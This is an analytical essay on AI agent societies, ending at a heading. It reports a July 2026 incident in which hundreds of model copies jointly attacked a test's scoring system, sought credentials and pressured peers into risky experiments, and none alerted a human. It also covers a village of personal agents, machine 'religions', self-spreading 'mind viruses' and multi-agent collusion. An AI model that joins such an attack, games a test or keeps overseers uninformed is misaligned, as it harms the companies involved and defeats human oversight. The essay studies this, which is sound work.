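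The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted there. The founder did not realise it had started anything and thought the others had discovered messaging at the same time.

About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, reasoning that the newcomer could "take over research". The newcomer decided to delegate and "not own everything", and then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

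METR estimates that this organiser sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. The share was closer to 20% on its first day and about 5% two days later, when other coordinators had become busier. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed on parts of them. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the organiser.

The copy that kept making proposals the longest had no formal authority over the others, and most assignments came from someone else. Its advantages were its predecessor's notes and the time to use them. This fits what Ji and colleagues found, but the July record also shows why that copy could continue for longer than the rest.

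Leaders were also partly replaceable. Early on 12 July many agents stopped running at once, for reasons METR could not establish. By then all eleven of the attack's main coordinators had gone. Activity fell sharply, but on 13 July another agent was coordinating much of the remaining work.

### Rules for shared work

The agents soon developed words for managing what they shared. They used HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal, and they called whoever was responsible for a file or a piece of work its "owner".

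In one case these rules worked much as they might in a well-run office. A team depended on a file that only its owner, agent B, was supposed to change. The file disappeared and B did not reply. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because that would break the rule. D looked for a precedent and found that another agent had once waited a while and then stepped in. D announced a countdown and, when nobody objected, restored the file. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over.

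Other cases went badly. One agent invited vetoes on a risky proposal, allowed about 40 seconds for them and went ahead when none arrived. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD, and suspected a "reckless or malign" agent. A third saw many agents ignoring a hold but respected it anyway. METR describes complaints and attempts to repair the damage, but no penalties. The rules were conventions becoming norms, since agents disapproved of breaches but didn't punish them.

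The group also had trouble correcting its mistakes. One agent wrongly predicted when the next technical interruption would come, and persuaded others to hurry their plans. Much of the group's work was designed to satisfy a check that the agents wrongly believed OpenAI had included in the test. Hundreds of agents divided up this work without discovering that it was unnecessary. Copies of one model that have read the same document may be particularly bad at noticing an error they all make.

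### Customs that spread

METR traced some customs from one agent to another. On 9 July an agent made a mailbox, a place on the board for messages addressed to it alone, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent, apparently unaware of the first, made one too because the board had become too crowded, and other agents gradually began to use it. Later that day an agent looked at a third agent's mailbox, called it a "new convention" in its reasoning and made its own.

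The idea was invented twice, which suggests that it came easily to this model. Many mailboxes on the board would therefore not be enough to show that agents had learned from one another. The third step does show such learning, because the agent's reasoning records what it copied.

On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted response. Anyone could post under any name, so after this some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically, which let readers check that a message came from the same sender as earlier ones. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and had signed 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

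### Risking one's own task for the group

Some of the group's experiments would probably ruin the task of any agent that ran them. The organiser appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. One agent was allowed to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", a video game term for dying without a second chance. Another agreed to a dangerous test and promised to report back, but was never heard from again. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

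Recruiters could be pushy. When an agent that had promised to run an experiment tried to put it off for two hours, a recruiter replied that its own chance of passing was already gone and that the result would help hundreds of others, and asked the agent to "please honor" its commitment. The agent reasoned that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget but that fairness required it to go ahead. It apparently decided to run the experiment, though METR could not confirm that it did.

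How much loyalty this shows depends on what the volunteers thought they were giving up. Many believed they could no longer pass. One agent with a very large budget left concluded that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was therefore rational. An agent in that position gives up almost nothing by helping. An agent with a real chance of passing had more to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own minutes before finishing, because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit. Others had already tried the idea, some of them near the end of their budgets.

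Copies that accept losses for a shared goal count as one agent, by the reasoning that Arbel and colleagues apply to identical twins. The July agents only partly fit that description, since some weighed their own success against the group's and chose their own.

Self-interest also explains much of the cooperation. METR had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons:

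| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about or reach the test's scoring system | 97 |
| To find solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Because another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| To help peers or the group, or return a favour | 21 |

So most agents expected to gain something for their own task. Even so, they routinely shared discoveries they had no further use for, and METR did not notice any agents leaving the general work to others to concentrate on their own. Agents wrote about their "peers" and the "collective".

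The agents' readiness to help may have come from training. An OpenAI researcher told METR that they had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. They may also have mistaken requests on the board for instructions. Some form of kinship between copies may also explain the behaviour, but METR's evidence is not enough to distinguish this explanation from the other two.

### Dissent, and why nobody told a human

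Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing.

There were exceptions. One agent called the attack malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another kept taking part but would not restart or delete the company's machines. A third wanted to email a researcher for access to some data and asked the board for consent. An agent there vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the third agent obeyed. The custom of asking for consent, which was for managing shared work, therefore also served as an ethical restraint at least once.

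None of the agents warned a human. In a search of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, while others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one. A few reported problems to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

In Vaid's experiments, a warning from one teammate sharply reduced cheating. The agent that stayed out of the attack stated its objection in its private reasoning, which other agents could not read. A few objections on the board might have changed more minds, but the July record doesn't show whether they would have.

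### How reliable the account is

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they would cover and could remove confidential information from their report. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six closely match questions METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

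The team had records of slightly more than 90% of the activity on the main board, far more than three people could read. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise these records, although copies of that model had taken part in the incident. The model made errors that the team did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it read about. METR warns that the model may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

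The exact messages are firmer evidence than the classifications. The organiser's 10% share is an estimate that combines two ways of identifying assignments, and the investigators did not have time to check the table of motives carefully. They also could not run the main model again, so nobody has tested whether another group of its copies would produce an organiser, recruiters or vetoes. It is also unclear how much the coordination helped. The agents reached some milestones that METR doubts a single agent could have, but by 13 July they had not achieved their main goal.

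### Whether to call it a civilisation

*Project Sid* defines a civilisation as an advanced society with highly developed institutions, as seen in specialised roles, organised government and progress in fields such as science, art and commerce. It claims only that agents can reach "significant milestones towards AI civilizations". Altera's *What is Project Sid?* likewise calls the simulations a first step towards exploring what such a civilisation would look like. The company's chief executive went further in a video, calling Sid "the first-ever agent civilization", according to Slashdot's *1,000 Autonomous AI Agents Collaborating?*. A reader there replied that it sounded like "a lot of random stuff expressed via Minecraft".

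The reader has a point about some of the evidence. According to the video, the agents collected 32% of all the items in Minecraft. *Project Sid* gives almost the same figure, about a third, for 49 agents that, as in an earlier test, started too far apart to interact. If the two figures describe the same result, it is a total for agents exploring separately and is not evidence of civilisation. The number of items also stopped rising at that level in repeated runs. The narrator says that the company runs these worlds every day and that they are "always different", which suggests that nothing carries over from one to the next.

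No designer encouraged the agents of July 2026 to form a society, which makes them a better case. They had specialised roles, working rules and a little trade. For example, two agents agreed to watch over each other's work. METR calls them a "collective" and sometimes a "swarm". Pillay (2026) prefers the word "culture" in the TIME article *AI Is Developing a Culture of Its Own. That Could Be Dangerous*.

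Culture requires that something outlast the members who began it, and there is some evidence of this, though not much. The organiser inherited its predecessor's notes. After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the custom of signing messages, though METR did not investigate what else they adopted.

Agents did not learn every recurring habit from earlier agents. OpenAI says that it erased an earlier board on 6 July, and agents that had never seen it made new ones within two days. The habit of making boards must therefore have come from the model. Training, where OpenAI had seen such boards since May, may have reinforced it. Signing is better evidence of culture, because the later agents found it on the board.

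The word "civilisation" implies much more than this group achieved. Its busiest period lasted only a few days, it could not enforce its rules, and it depended on computing budgets it did not control. The group comes closer than Moltbook to meeting Lee and colleagues' requirements for a society, since its members clearly made their own decisions and sometimes put their own tasks before the group's. But it lacked a settled way to resolve disputes and the time to develop one. Huxiu, after reviewing several such experiments, also considers it an open question whether groups of agents can form a stable social order.

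### The agent village of June 2026

A month before the incident, agents had formed another kind of community, with their owners' full approval. Edge Esmeralda is a temporary village in Healdsburg, California, where people from technology, science and the arts live together for up to four weeks. Edge Esmeralda (2026) asked in its advance plan whether personal agents could help a real community deliberate, coordinate and govern itself better. Two of the organisers, who had an interest in the project's success, wrote the Cosmos Institute's account, *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*.

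Each of the 239 agents served one resident. They recommended events, signed their owners up for them and negotiated with other agents over whom their owners should meet. Of the 11,593 negotiations, 82% ended within two exchanges. The negotiations led to 572 suggested meetings, and in 147 cases both people accepted and began to chat.

A resident built the agents a forum, where they wrote 469 posts and worked on a "living constitution". Huxiu says the agents drafted the constitution spontaneously, but Cosmos Institute does not say how much the owners prompted them, so its origin is as uncertain as that of the famous themes on Moltbook. The forum was quiet, averaging about two posts per agent in four weeks, whereas the July agents each left nearly 60 messages and files in less than a week.

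An agent called PoolParty proposed packaging and selling the discussions on the agents' shared forum, and others objected that this would turn a community into a content business. In another discussion, two apparent participants turned out to be posting from the same account.

Residents created 82 AI personas to distribute a community fund. Each persona judged the proposals separately, and a program combined their judgements to award $1,000 in each of ten rounds. This arrangement needed no leader or persuasion. However, the personas' owners did not confirm the final awards, and Cosmos Institute thinks people would need clear ways to approve, correct and withdraw such decisions if more were at stake.

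The two groups had different loyalties. The village agents worked for their owners and in doing so used up a shared supply of computing credits. Cosmos Institute concludes that agents can each serve their own user well and still harm the community. The July agents often helped one another in ways that harmed OpenAI and Hugging Face. They had working rules but no charter. The village did have a charter, but its organisers report no case in which it restrained an agent.

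Neither group can show whether leaders help agents work together better, because nobody ran the same agents with and without leaders. One of the village's organisers has proposed such a comparison, which would test personal agents that deal with one another directly against a central coordinator and against a middle layer of agents that each oversee a group.

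## Whether machines could have a religion

Moltbook had a church with prophets and scripture within two days of opening. Whether this is a religion depends on the definition, and scholars of religion have never agreed on one. Three accounts are useful for thinking about machines because they rely on different evidence, namely what an agent believes, what a group does together, and what its members will give up.

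### Belief, community and sacrifice

The anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion in 1871 as belief in spiritual beings, such as gods, ghosts and the souls of rivers. He thought it began as an attempt to explain puzzling experiences like dreams and death. By this definition, a single machine could have a religion. But it is hard to tell whether a machine believes anything, since a language model will write a prayer for one user and a refutation of it for the next. Better evidence would be an agent that regularly took a god into account when nobody had raised the subject, for instance by putting off a task because the god disapproved.

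Tylor's definition fits some traditions badly, including forms of Buddhism in which gods matter little. The sociologist Émile Durkheim avoided this problem in 1912 by defining a religion as a system of beliefs and practices about sacred things, which a group sets apart and protects with prohibitions. These beliefs and practices unite the followers into a moral community. Durkheim thought that people who gather for a rite feel a shared excitement, attribute it to the sacred thing, and so end up revering their own group.

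A file from the July 2026 incident is a hard case for this definition. Only the file's owner was supposed to change it, and when it disappeared, another agent hesitated to restore it from a copy. But this prohibition was practical, and the agent set it aside once the work required it. Agents would protect a sacred file even when doing so served no other purpose. To have a religion, they would also need to repeat some rite concerning the file and recognise one another as fellow members with obligations.

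In 2009 Joseph Henrich argued that people evolved to give more weight to beliefs, including beliefs about gods, when others back them with acts that nonbelievers would be unwilling to perform, such as fasting or celibacy. Someone who eats a strange mushroom, for example, probably believes it is safe, while someone who only says so may be lying. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler's study of 83 nineteenth-century American communes gives the idea some support. Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but strict demands made no such difference in secular ones.

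Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent is committed to a creed. If the agent would write "I believe" on request whether or not it was committed, reading those words doesn't change that probability. But if a committed agent would give up half its computing budget for the creed 80% of the time, and an uncommitted one 20% of the time, seeing the agent do it raises the probability of commitment to 80%.

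It is less clear what counts as a sacrifice for an agent. Even the July volunteers' sacrifices would be poor evidence of faith, since many of the volunteers thought they had nothing left to lose.

### Seeing someone behind events

None of these accounts explains why people everywhere come up with gods. The psychologist Justin Barrett suggested in 2000 that the human mind is too quick to detect agents, meaning beings that act on purpose. If being caught by a predator is 1,000 times as bad as running from a rustle in the grass, it is better to run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000. If one rustle in 200 is a predator, someone who always runs will be wrong 199 times out of 200 but still better off. A mind this quick to detect agents will also suspect that someone is behind storms and illnesses.

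The anthropologist Pascal Boyer added an account of which suspicions last. Ideas are easy to remember and retell if they break one or two ordinary expectations and meet the rest. A ghost walks through walls, but it also listens, remembers insults and gets angry, so people can reason about it as they would about a person. Gods are also worth thinking about because they tend to know what people most want to hide from one another, such as who has lied or stolen.

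Language models never had to escape predators, but they could still inherit the human habit of suspecting that some being is behind an unexplained event, because their training text comes from people who had that habit. Boyer's account, in which ideas of slightly odd beings spread better than ideas of ordinary or wholly bizarre ones, may carry over more directly, since AI agents also pass on some ideas more faithfully than others. Researchers could test it with the telephone game by starting some chains of agents with a slightly odd being and others with an ordinary or a wholly bizarre one.

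Training might also produce a machine version of Barrett's bias. An agent that overlooks a hidden check on its work may fail, whereas one that imagines a check usually wastes only some effort. In July 2026 hundreds of agents worked to satisfy a check that did not exist, which looks a little like working for an unseen judge. The supposed judge was OpenAI, a real company that does check what its agents do, so the error was closer to misjudging an employer than to inventing a god. Somebody wrote nearly everything in an agent's context, so an agent is usually right to guess that there is someone behind what it reads.

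### A robot that reasons its way to a god

Isaac Asimov's short story "Reason" (1941) is about a robot whose religion comes from argument. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, assemble the robot QT-1, or Cutie, on a space station that beams solar energy to Earth. When they tell Cutie that they made it, it refuses to believe them. It reasons roughly as follows:

1. No being can create another that is superior to itself.
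2. Cutie is stronger than the engineers, reasons better and does not need sleep.
3. So the engineers did not create Cutie.
4. Everything on the station, including the humans, serves the machine that converts the energy.
5. So that machine, the "Master", created humans and later replaced them with robots, its better servants.

Cutie converts the station's other robots. They bow to the converter, call Cutie its prophet and keep the engineers out of the control room. Powell and Donovan try to refute Cutie by building another robot in front of it, but Cutie replies that they only assembled parts the Master had made.

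In Isaac Asimov's story "Reason", the robot Cutie argues that no being can create one superior to itself, so humans can't have made it, and its creator must be the energy converter that everything on the station serves. The first step is false, since people have built machines that beat them at chess. The last step doesn't follow either, because a thing can be served by everything around it without having created any of it. Yet no observation on the station can force Cutie to give up its belief, because it can always interpret a new fact to fit.

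Then a storm of electrons threatens to knock the beam off target, which would burn part of the Earth. The robots hold the beam perfectly steady, because they think the Master wants the dials kept in balance. The engineers conclude that Cutie's beliefs don't matter as long as it does the job. But an owner who checks only the quality of the work would never learn that the machines had a religion, and would have no warning if that religion one day required them to do something else.

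Today's agents are unlikely to repeat Cutie's reasoning about its origins, because their training text describes how companies build language models. They are more likely to be wrong about things that text can't include, such as who is running them and for what purpose.

### The Church of Molt

Crustafarianism, the lobster religion on Moltbook, has at least two founding stories. Ning Li traced it to a post of 29 January 2026, which announced that the Church of Molt was open and that 63 "Prophet seats" remained. The next day, according to ForkLog, a man wrote on social media that his agent had designed the faith, its website and its theology while he slept, and that he woke to "43 prophets". Hyde (2026), in *Prophet bots*, instead credits an agent called RenBot, which took the title "The Shellbreaker". Several agents may have written different parts.

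Even if the owner's story is true, it doesn't establish how much of the work was the agent's own. An agent might write scripture overnight whether it was told to start a funny religion or only to join a forum, but in the first case it would be carrying out a person's idea. The owner also had a reason to prefer the more surprising version.

The doctrine is about memory loss. According to Hyde, RenBot's text describes an early time when each agent lived in "one brittle shell", meaning a single context. When the shell cracked, the agent's identity scattered, until a being called the Claw taught agents to moult, shedding what was stale and keeping what was true. RenBot added three shells, three rituals, 32 verses and an oath for prophets. Fortune (2026) calls the guiding text "The Book of Molt". Zhang and colleagues also found a lobster god called Lorb and a promise of survival through backups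 of SOUL.md, the file that describes an agent's personality.

The church's website lists five tenets:

1. Memory is sacred.
2. The shell is mutable.
3. Serve without subservience.
4. The heartbeat is prayer.
5. Context is consciousness.

The fourth refers to the heartbeat that wakes an agent every few hours. Much of this is sound advice about software, expressed in religious language. An agent whose context is about to run out benefits from saving its notes, whether or not the Claw exists. Hyde quotes the verse "Praise the bug report", and RenBot itself called the religion "a practical myth".

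Crustafarianism was the most notable of the 50 religious communities that Zhang and colleagues counted in Moltbook's first nine days. Yet its community had only 153 posts and 51 subscribers, about 0.1% of the site's posts and 0.2% of its agents. The church later claimed 1,061 adherents on its website, but joining took an agent almost no effort.

It is also doubtful that the faith passed from agent to agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for self-spreading ideas on Moltbook and found several attempts to start them, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. In an earlier version of his study, Li found that about 91% of the material on Moltbook's six famous themes, including this one, was in top-level posts, not replies, so agents or their owners were mostly announcing these ideas rather than discussing them.

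*Let There Be Claws* (2026) grouped posts by topic and found several religious groups, one of them with the keywords "holy completion, infinite context, eternal prompt, amen". It reports sermons, testimonials and doctrinal disputes, and suggests that templates in the agents' instructions, coordination among the agents, or both could explain them. Templates seem the likelier explanation, at least for the keywords, because independent believers would not usually string together the same unusual phrases. The disputes would be better evidence of a religious community if the same agents kept returning to argue.

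### Faiths that researchers planted

In *Project Sid*, researchers supplied the religion themselves. They chose Pastafarianism, an existing parody religion whose god is the Flying Spaghetti Monster, and put 20 priests into a Minecraft world of 500 agents, making them eager to win converts. An agent that mentioned "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" counted as a direct convert, and one that mentioned only "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect convert. Both numbers were still rising when the simulation ended.

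These counts measure how far the words spread, not how many agents converted. An agent that replied "I don't believe in the Spaghetti Monster" would count as a direct convert, and one that wanted pasta for dinner would count as an indirect one. A more informative test would have removed the priests to see whether anyone kept preaching, or checked whether converts would give up food or tools for the faith. Pastafarianism was also an awkward choice because the models' training data very probably presented it as a joke, so the agents may have been playing along.

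One of the "mind viruses" that Papadopoulos and colleagues bred for their ability to spread came closer to a religious practice, though nobody designed it as a religion. It invited each agent to join a covenant to write down its position on the rights of AIs, tell the next agent it met that it had inherent worth, and record that the other had existed, so that no mind would be erased without a witness. Each agent's context was wiped between meetings, leaving only its files.

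As the message passed along one chain, it lost its position on rights but kept the practice of treating the next mind as real, writing this down and asking it to do the same. In a late message, an agent described this as a moral practice and not "a metaphysical claim". This is only one example, and the agents had little else to do, but it suggests that a machine religion could be easier to find in what agents repeatedly do than in what they say they believe.

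### Two copies of Claude left to talk

In tests described in its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them only an open invitation, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity. Some included Sanskrit words, emoji or blank messages representing silence.

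In 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared 96 times on average and "eternal" 54 times. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher recalls that basically all of the transcripts in a first batch followed the same path. Anthropic says it did not intentionally train the model to do this. The drift also interrupted other work. In tests where the model had a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns.

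Some retellings exaggerate the finding. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* reports that about 100% of conversations reach the spiritual stage. Anthropic says that 90% to 100% included talk about consciousness, but only that "most" reached the spiritual stage. The copies almost never mentioned supernatural beings. When they could end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage began.

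Feedback between the copies could explain both results. Claude tends to be warm and to build on what its partner says, and here its partner had the same tendencies. If each message were 10% more effusive than the one before, the tone would be about twice as effusive after seven turns and 17 times as effusive after thirty. Nobody has measured effusiveness this way, but the calculation shows how a tendency barely noticeable in a short chat could dominate a long one.

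The later results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises. Each model again had 200 conversations of 30 turns. Opus 4.1 ended in the blissful state 32% of the time, but this ending disappeared from the 4.5 models onwards. Conversations still petered out in other ways. Two-thirds of those between copies of Sonnet 4.6 shrank to single emoji, and in 55% of its conversations Mythos Preview got stuck talking about being unable to stop. Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty, while Opus 4.6 most often discussed whether it was only performing.

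These conversations were so alike that they probably reflect the model's own tendencies, which is a reason not to call them a religion or even a culture. The copies inherited no tradition and left nothing to the next pair, and the bliss disappeared with a new version of the model.

### Beliefs that people and chatbots built together

In the spring of 2025 some people who talked to chatbots at length, especially to OpenAI's GPT-4o, began to share mystical ideas about spirals, recursion and awakening. Adele Lopez, a writer on the forum LessWrong, collected many examples that year. Typically a chatbot took on a persona that described itself as newly awake, and the user came to see it as a companion or guide. Users then posted texts called "seeds", which others could paste into a chatbot to bring out a similar persona. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the participants.

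The ideas spread mostly through people. The chatbots could not contact each other, so one user would copy text from a conversation to a forum, and another would paste it into a new conversation. The chatbots supplied much of the wording and a great deal of encouragement. Users and chatbots were both necessary, so it is hard to say whose beliefs these were.

A smaller case began with odd strings of characters that made early GPT models behave strangely. In a talk published as Sea of Faith Network's *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*, Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, describes how Matthew Watkins saw a sign of something transcendent in the figures that the models produced in response to these strings. One of them, "petertodd", may have got its name from a cryptocurrency expert mentioned in the training data. Watkins knew this but was not put off, and he coined the term "LLM theism".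 The small community that grew up around such figures now includes AI-generated priestesses, and AI-generated professors of theology who comment on their messages.

### Where the religious language comes from

The same vocabulary recurs in these cases. Papadopoulos and colleagues noticed that their mind viruses were full of references to resonance, echoes, consciousness and persistence, even when the viruses were about whales or national supremacy. They note the similarity to the blissful Claude conversations and to the personas that Lopez collected.

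The researchers first asked whether such language had survived because it helps ideas to spread. They compared their viruses, which had gone through many rounds of rewriting and selection, with newly written ones that had gone through none. Themes of consciousness or persistence appeared in 99% of the selected texts and 96% of the new ones, so selection had added almost nothing, and the model that wrote the texts had included the themes from the start. When the researchers reworded the model's instructions to remove hints, such as the name of the soul file, the figure fell to 53%, which means part of the effect came from the instructions. Almost all the other models they tried also linked these themes with the spreading of ideas.

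This is good evidence that the models were imitating language they had already learned. Human text about ideas that take hold of people is full of prophets and revelations. In the two models whose internal activity the researchers examined, the activity accompanying the viral language was closest to that of personas such as "oracle". Crustafarian scripture borrows even more openly. The website's book of Genesis begins "In the beginning was the Prompt", which adapts the first line of John's Gospel, then turns to the formless void of the biblical Genesis.

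Imitation does not explain everything. Removing the mystical themes made the viruses somewhat less successful on average, particularly the harmful ones. Once a model has learned to associate prophecy with spreading the word, prophetic language may prompt it to do so. Papadopoulos and colleagues found some sign of this when they artificially strengthened the corresponding activity inside the two models, which then messaged other agents more often. They warn that this result may be due to how they isolated the activity.

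Agents can also build on one another's inventions. One agent might mention a god, the next might treat the god as established and give it a law, and a third might write a commentary on the law. Each agent only has to continue the text it is given, without believing any of it. The conversations between two copies of Claude clearly show this sort of escalation. There is little evidence of it on Moltbook, because few agents there replied to replies. It is still more plausible that a person wrote Crustafarianism, or that an agent developed it from a person's idea.

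The philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach argued in 1841 that people make gods out of their own qualities and wishes. Crustafarianism fits this well, since it offers the lasting memory that agents lack. But a person writing a joke religion for agents would have thought of offering the same thing.

### Whether machines would have any use for a religion

Religions last among people partly because they meet human needs, which agents may not share. In *Religion among Robots*, Geraci (2024) expects that if robots ever become equivalent to humans, they will take an interest in religion. He thinks people will recognise that equivalence when robots ask to join religious communities without anyone having programmed them to. His prediction depends largely on what "equivalent" means. A machine could match people at every kind of work without sharing their fears or their need for company. If equivalence includes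 those too, his conclusion mostly restates his assumption.

Geraci also describes a theory by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge that gives a more specific reason for doubt. In this theory, people trade with one another for what they lack, but no other person can give them immortality, so they try to trade with gods for it. Geraci cautions that the theory may be quite wrong. If it is right, agents have less reason to turn to gods, because they can usually get what they lack. An operator can restore an agent's files, extend its budget or restart it. An agent that wants to be remembered can save a file, if it has permission, instead of turning to the Claw.

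The anthropologist Robin Dunbar emphasizes religion's effects on the body more than what it promises. In his account, religion began with trance and dancing in small groups. Moving in time with others releases endorphins, the brain's own painkillers, which strengthens the bonds within the group. Doctrines came much later, when people lived in towns too large for everyone to know each other and needed another basis for trust. Agents produce written doctrines easily, but they have no endorphins, so they lack the physical bonding that Dunbar places at the origin of religion.

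Building trust between strangers is the one function of religion that agents might need. The July agents' cryptographic signatures met only part of this need, because a signature doesn't show whether the sender will keep a promise. A commitment that requires sacrifice is supposed to show this.

The donor game would be a simple way to look for such a function. Researchers could give some populations a creed with a rite that destroys a little of each agent's wealth, others the same creed without the cost, and others no creed. If agents gave more to those who had performed the costly rite, and their populations ended up richer despite the loss, the rite would be serving that function. An invented creed would be best, since the models already know the theory and existing creeds such as Pastafarianism.

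### Which cases count

| Case | Belief in spirits or gods (Tylor) | Sacred things and a community (Durkheim) | Costly commitment (Henrich) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robots in "Reason" | Yes, if the Master counts as a spirit | Yes | Partly |
| Crustafarianism | In its texts only | Texts and rituals, but hardly a community | No evidence |
| *Project Sid*'s converts | Unknown | No evidence | Not measured |
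| Paired copies of Claude | Almost never | No | No |
| Spiral beliefs | For some of the people | The beginnings of one, among people | For some of the people |

Hyde is more generous to Crustafarianism, which she thinks qualifies as a religion on the usual understanding because it has beliefs, practices and scriptures about life's purpose. She notes that religions need neither a god nor much organisation. This describes the texts fairly, but one person could write all of them in an afternoon, and most people would call the result a made-up religion until somebody followed it. Zhang and colleagues see a parallel with Durkheim's view that groups create beliefs to give themselves shared meaning. However, the agents in their data seldom answered one another, which counts against the parallel because the agents lacked the kind of community Durkheim described.

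Asimov's fictional robots come closest to having a religion. They have a prophet, a place that outsiders may not enter, and a shared duty. Their commitment is harder to judge, because they defy their makers but lose nothing by it. The strongest real case is the spiral beliefs, which machines helped write. If they amount to a religion, it is a human one, because the followers who spent their time and risked their relationships were people.

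Whether a machine would have to be conscious to have a religion also depends on the definition. Sociologists can observe rites, prohibitions and sacrifices without knowing what anyone feels, and they study human religions largely in this way. A group of agents could pass Henrich's test without feeling anything, if they gave up something that mattered to their goals. Their conduct could also meet Durkheim's definition. But he argued that rites bind people through the excitement they feel, so something else would have to hold a group of unfeeling agents together.

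Belief is less clear. If believing in a god means being disposed to act as though the god exists, an unconscious machine can do it, as Cutie might. If believing also means feeling awe or a sense of the god's presence, an unconscious machine can't. Hyde draws on a distinction by the psychologists Gordon Allport and Michael Ross between practising religion for its social benefits and practising it for its own sake. She places Crustafarianism nearer the first, and points out that the second implies an inner life. Unlike Crustafarianism, Claude's conversations contain plenty of language about inner experience but no practice or community. This language isn't enough to tell whether Claude experienced anything, because the model learned the words from people describing their own experiences.

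## Why networked machines might fight one another

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes conflict between agents from miscoordination, in which they ruin each other's work even though their goals don't clash, and collusion, in which they cooperate in ways that harm everyone else.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, so that it moved right to make way for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, so that it moved left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Some of the overwritten work and ignored holds of July 2026 were probably miscoordination too.

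Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, for any case in which agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for another. In their example, language models shared a resource, such as the fish in a lake, and even the most advanced models used it up in nearly half of the test runs. Two traders who fail to agree on a sale that would have suited both are also in conflict by this definition. A narrower definition, which requires the parties to harm each other, excludes the traders but still covers the overfishing, because each catch leaves less for the others.

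Collusion is cooperation at the expense of outsiders. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and where two stations competed, adoption raised profit margins by 28%, at drivers' expense. The owners may not have intended this, since pricing algorithms can learn by themselves to keep prices high, as Calvano and his colleagues found.

### Wikipedia's bots

For years the best-known example of machines fighting came from Wikipedia, where volunteers run simple programs called bots to make routine edits. In 2017 Milena Tsvetkova and colleagues counted how often bots undid one another's edits between 2001 and 2010. On the English Wikipedia, each bot undid other bots' edits 105 times on average, while each human editor undid other people's edits about 3 times. Some pairs of bots went on undoing each other's edits for years.

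Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker re-examined the evidence later that year and objected that undoing an edit doesn't always involve a disagreement. Suppose an old page title redirects readers to an article, and editors rename the article. A bot updates the redirect. If the editors then change the name back, another bot restores the redirect. This counts as one bot reversing another, but both bots were doing the same job, and each edit was correct when it was made. Geiger and Halfaker concluded that most of the supposed fights were routine maintenance and that real conflicts were rare.

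A few bots did have incompatible rules and wasted each other's work. But they could not detect the problem or negotiate, and their owners could end it by changing a few lines of code. They are therefore poor evidence of how agents that could bargain would behave.

### Why fighting is a puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. Both sides suffer losses in a war, so both should prefer a settlement that reflects their chances of winning and avoids those losses.

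Suppose two agents, A and B, both want some computing capacity worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p = 0.6. Fighting costs A cA = 0.1 and B cB = 0.15, whoever wins. On average, a fight is worth p − cA = 0.5 to A and 1 − p − cB = 0.25 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to fighting, and B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 0.25. So any share for A between

p − cA and p + cB,

here between 0.5 and 0.75, is better for both than a fight.

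This range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Machines that can restore themselves from a backup may lose very little in a fight, so their range may be narrow. If each side's losses fall to 0.01, the range shrinks to between 0.59 and 0.61. A deal is still possible, but a small error in estimating p could make the two sides miss it. Owners may also suffer losses that their agents ignore, so the agents could fight over something their owners would gladly have shared.

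*Rationalist Explanations for War* argues that only two mechanisms can explain on strictly rational grounds why such deals fail. The sides may have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. The paper also considers stakes that cannot be divided, but finds this explanation less convincing.

### Private information

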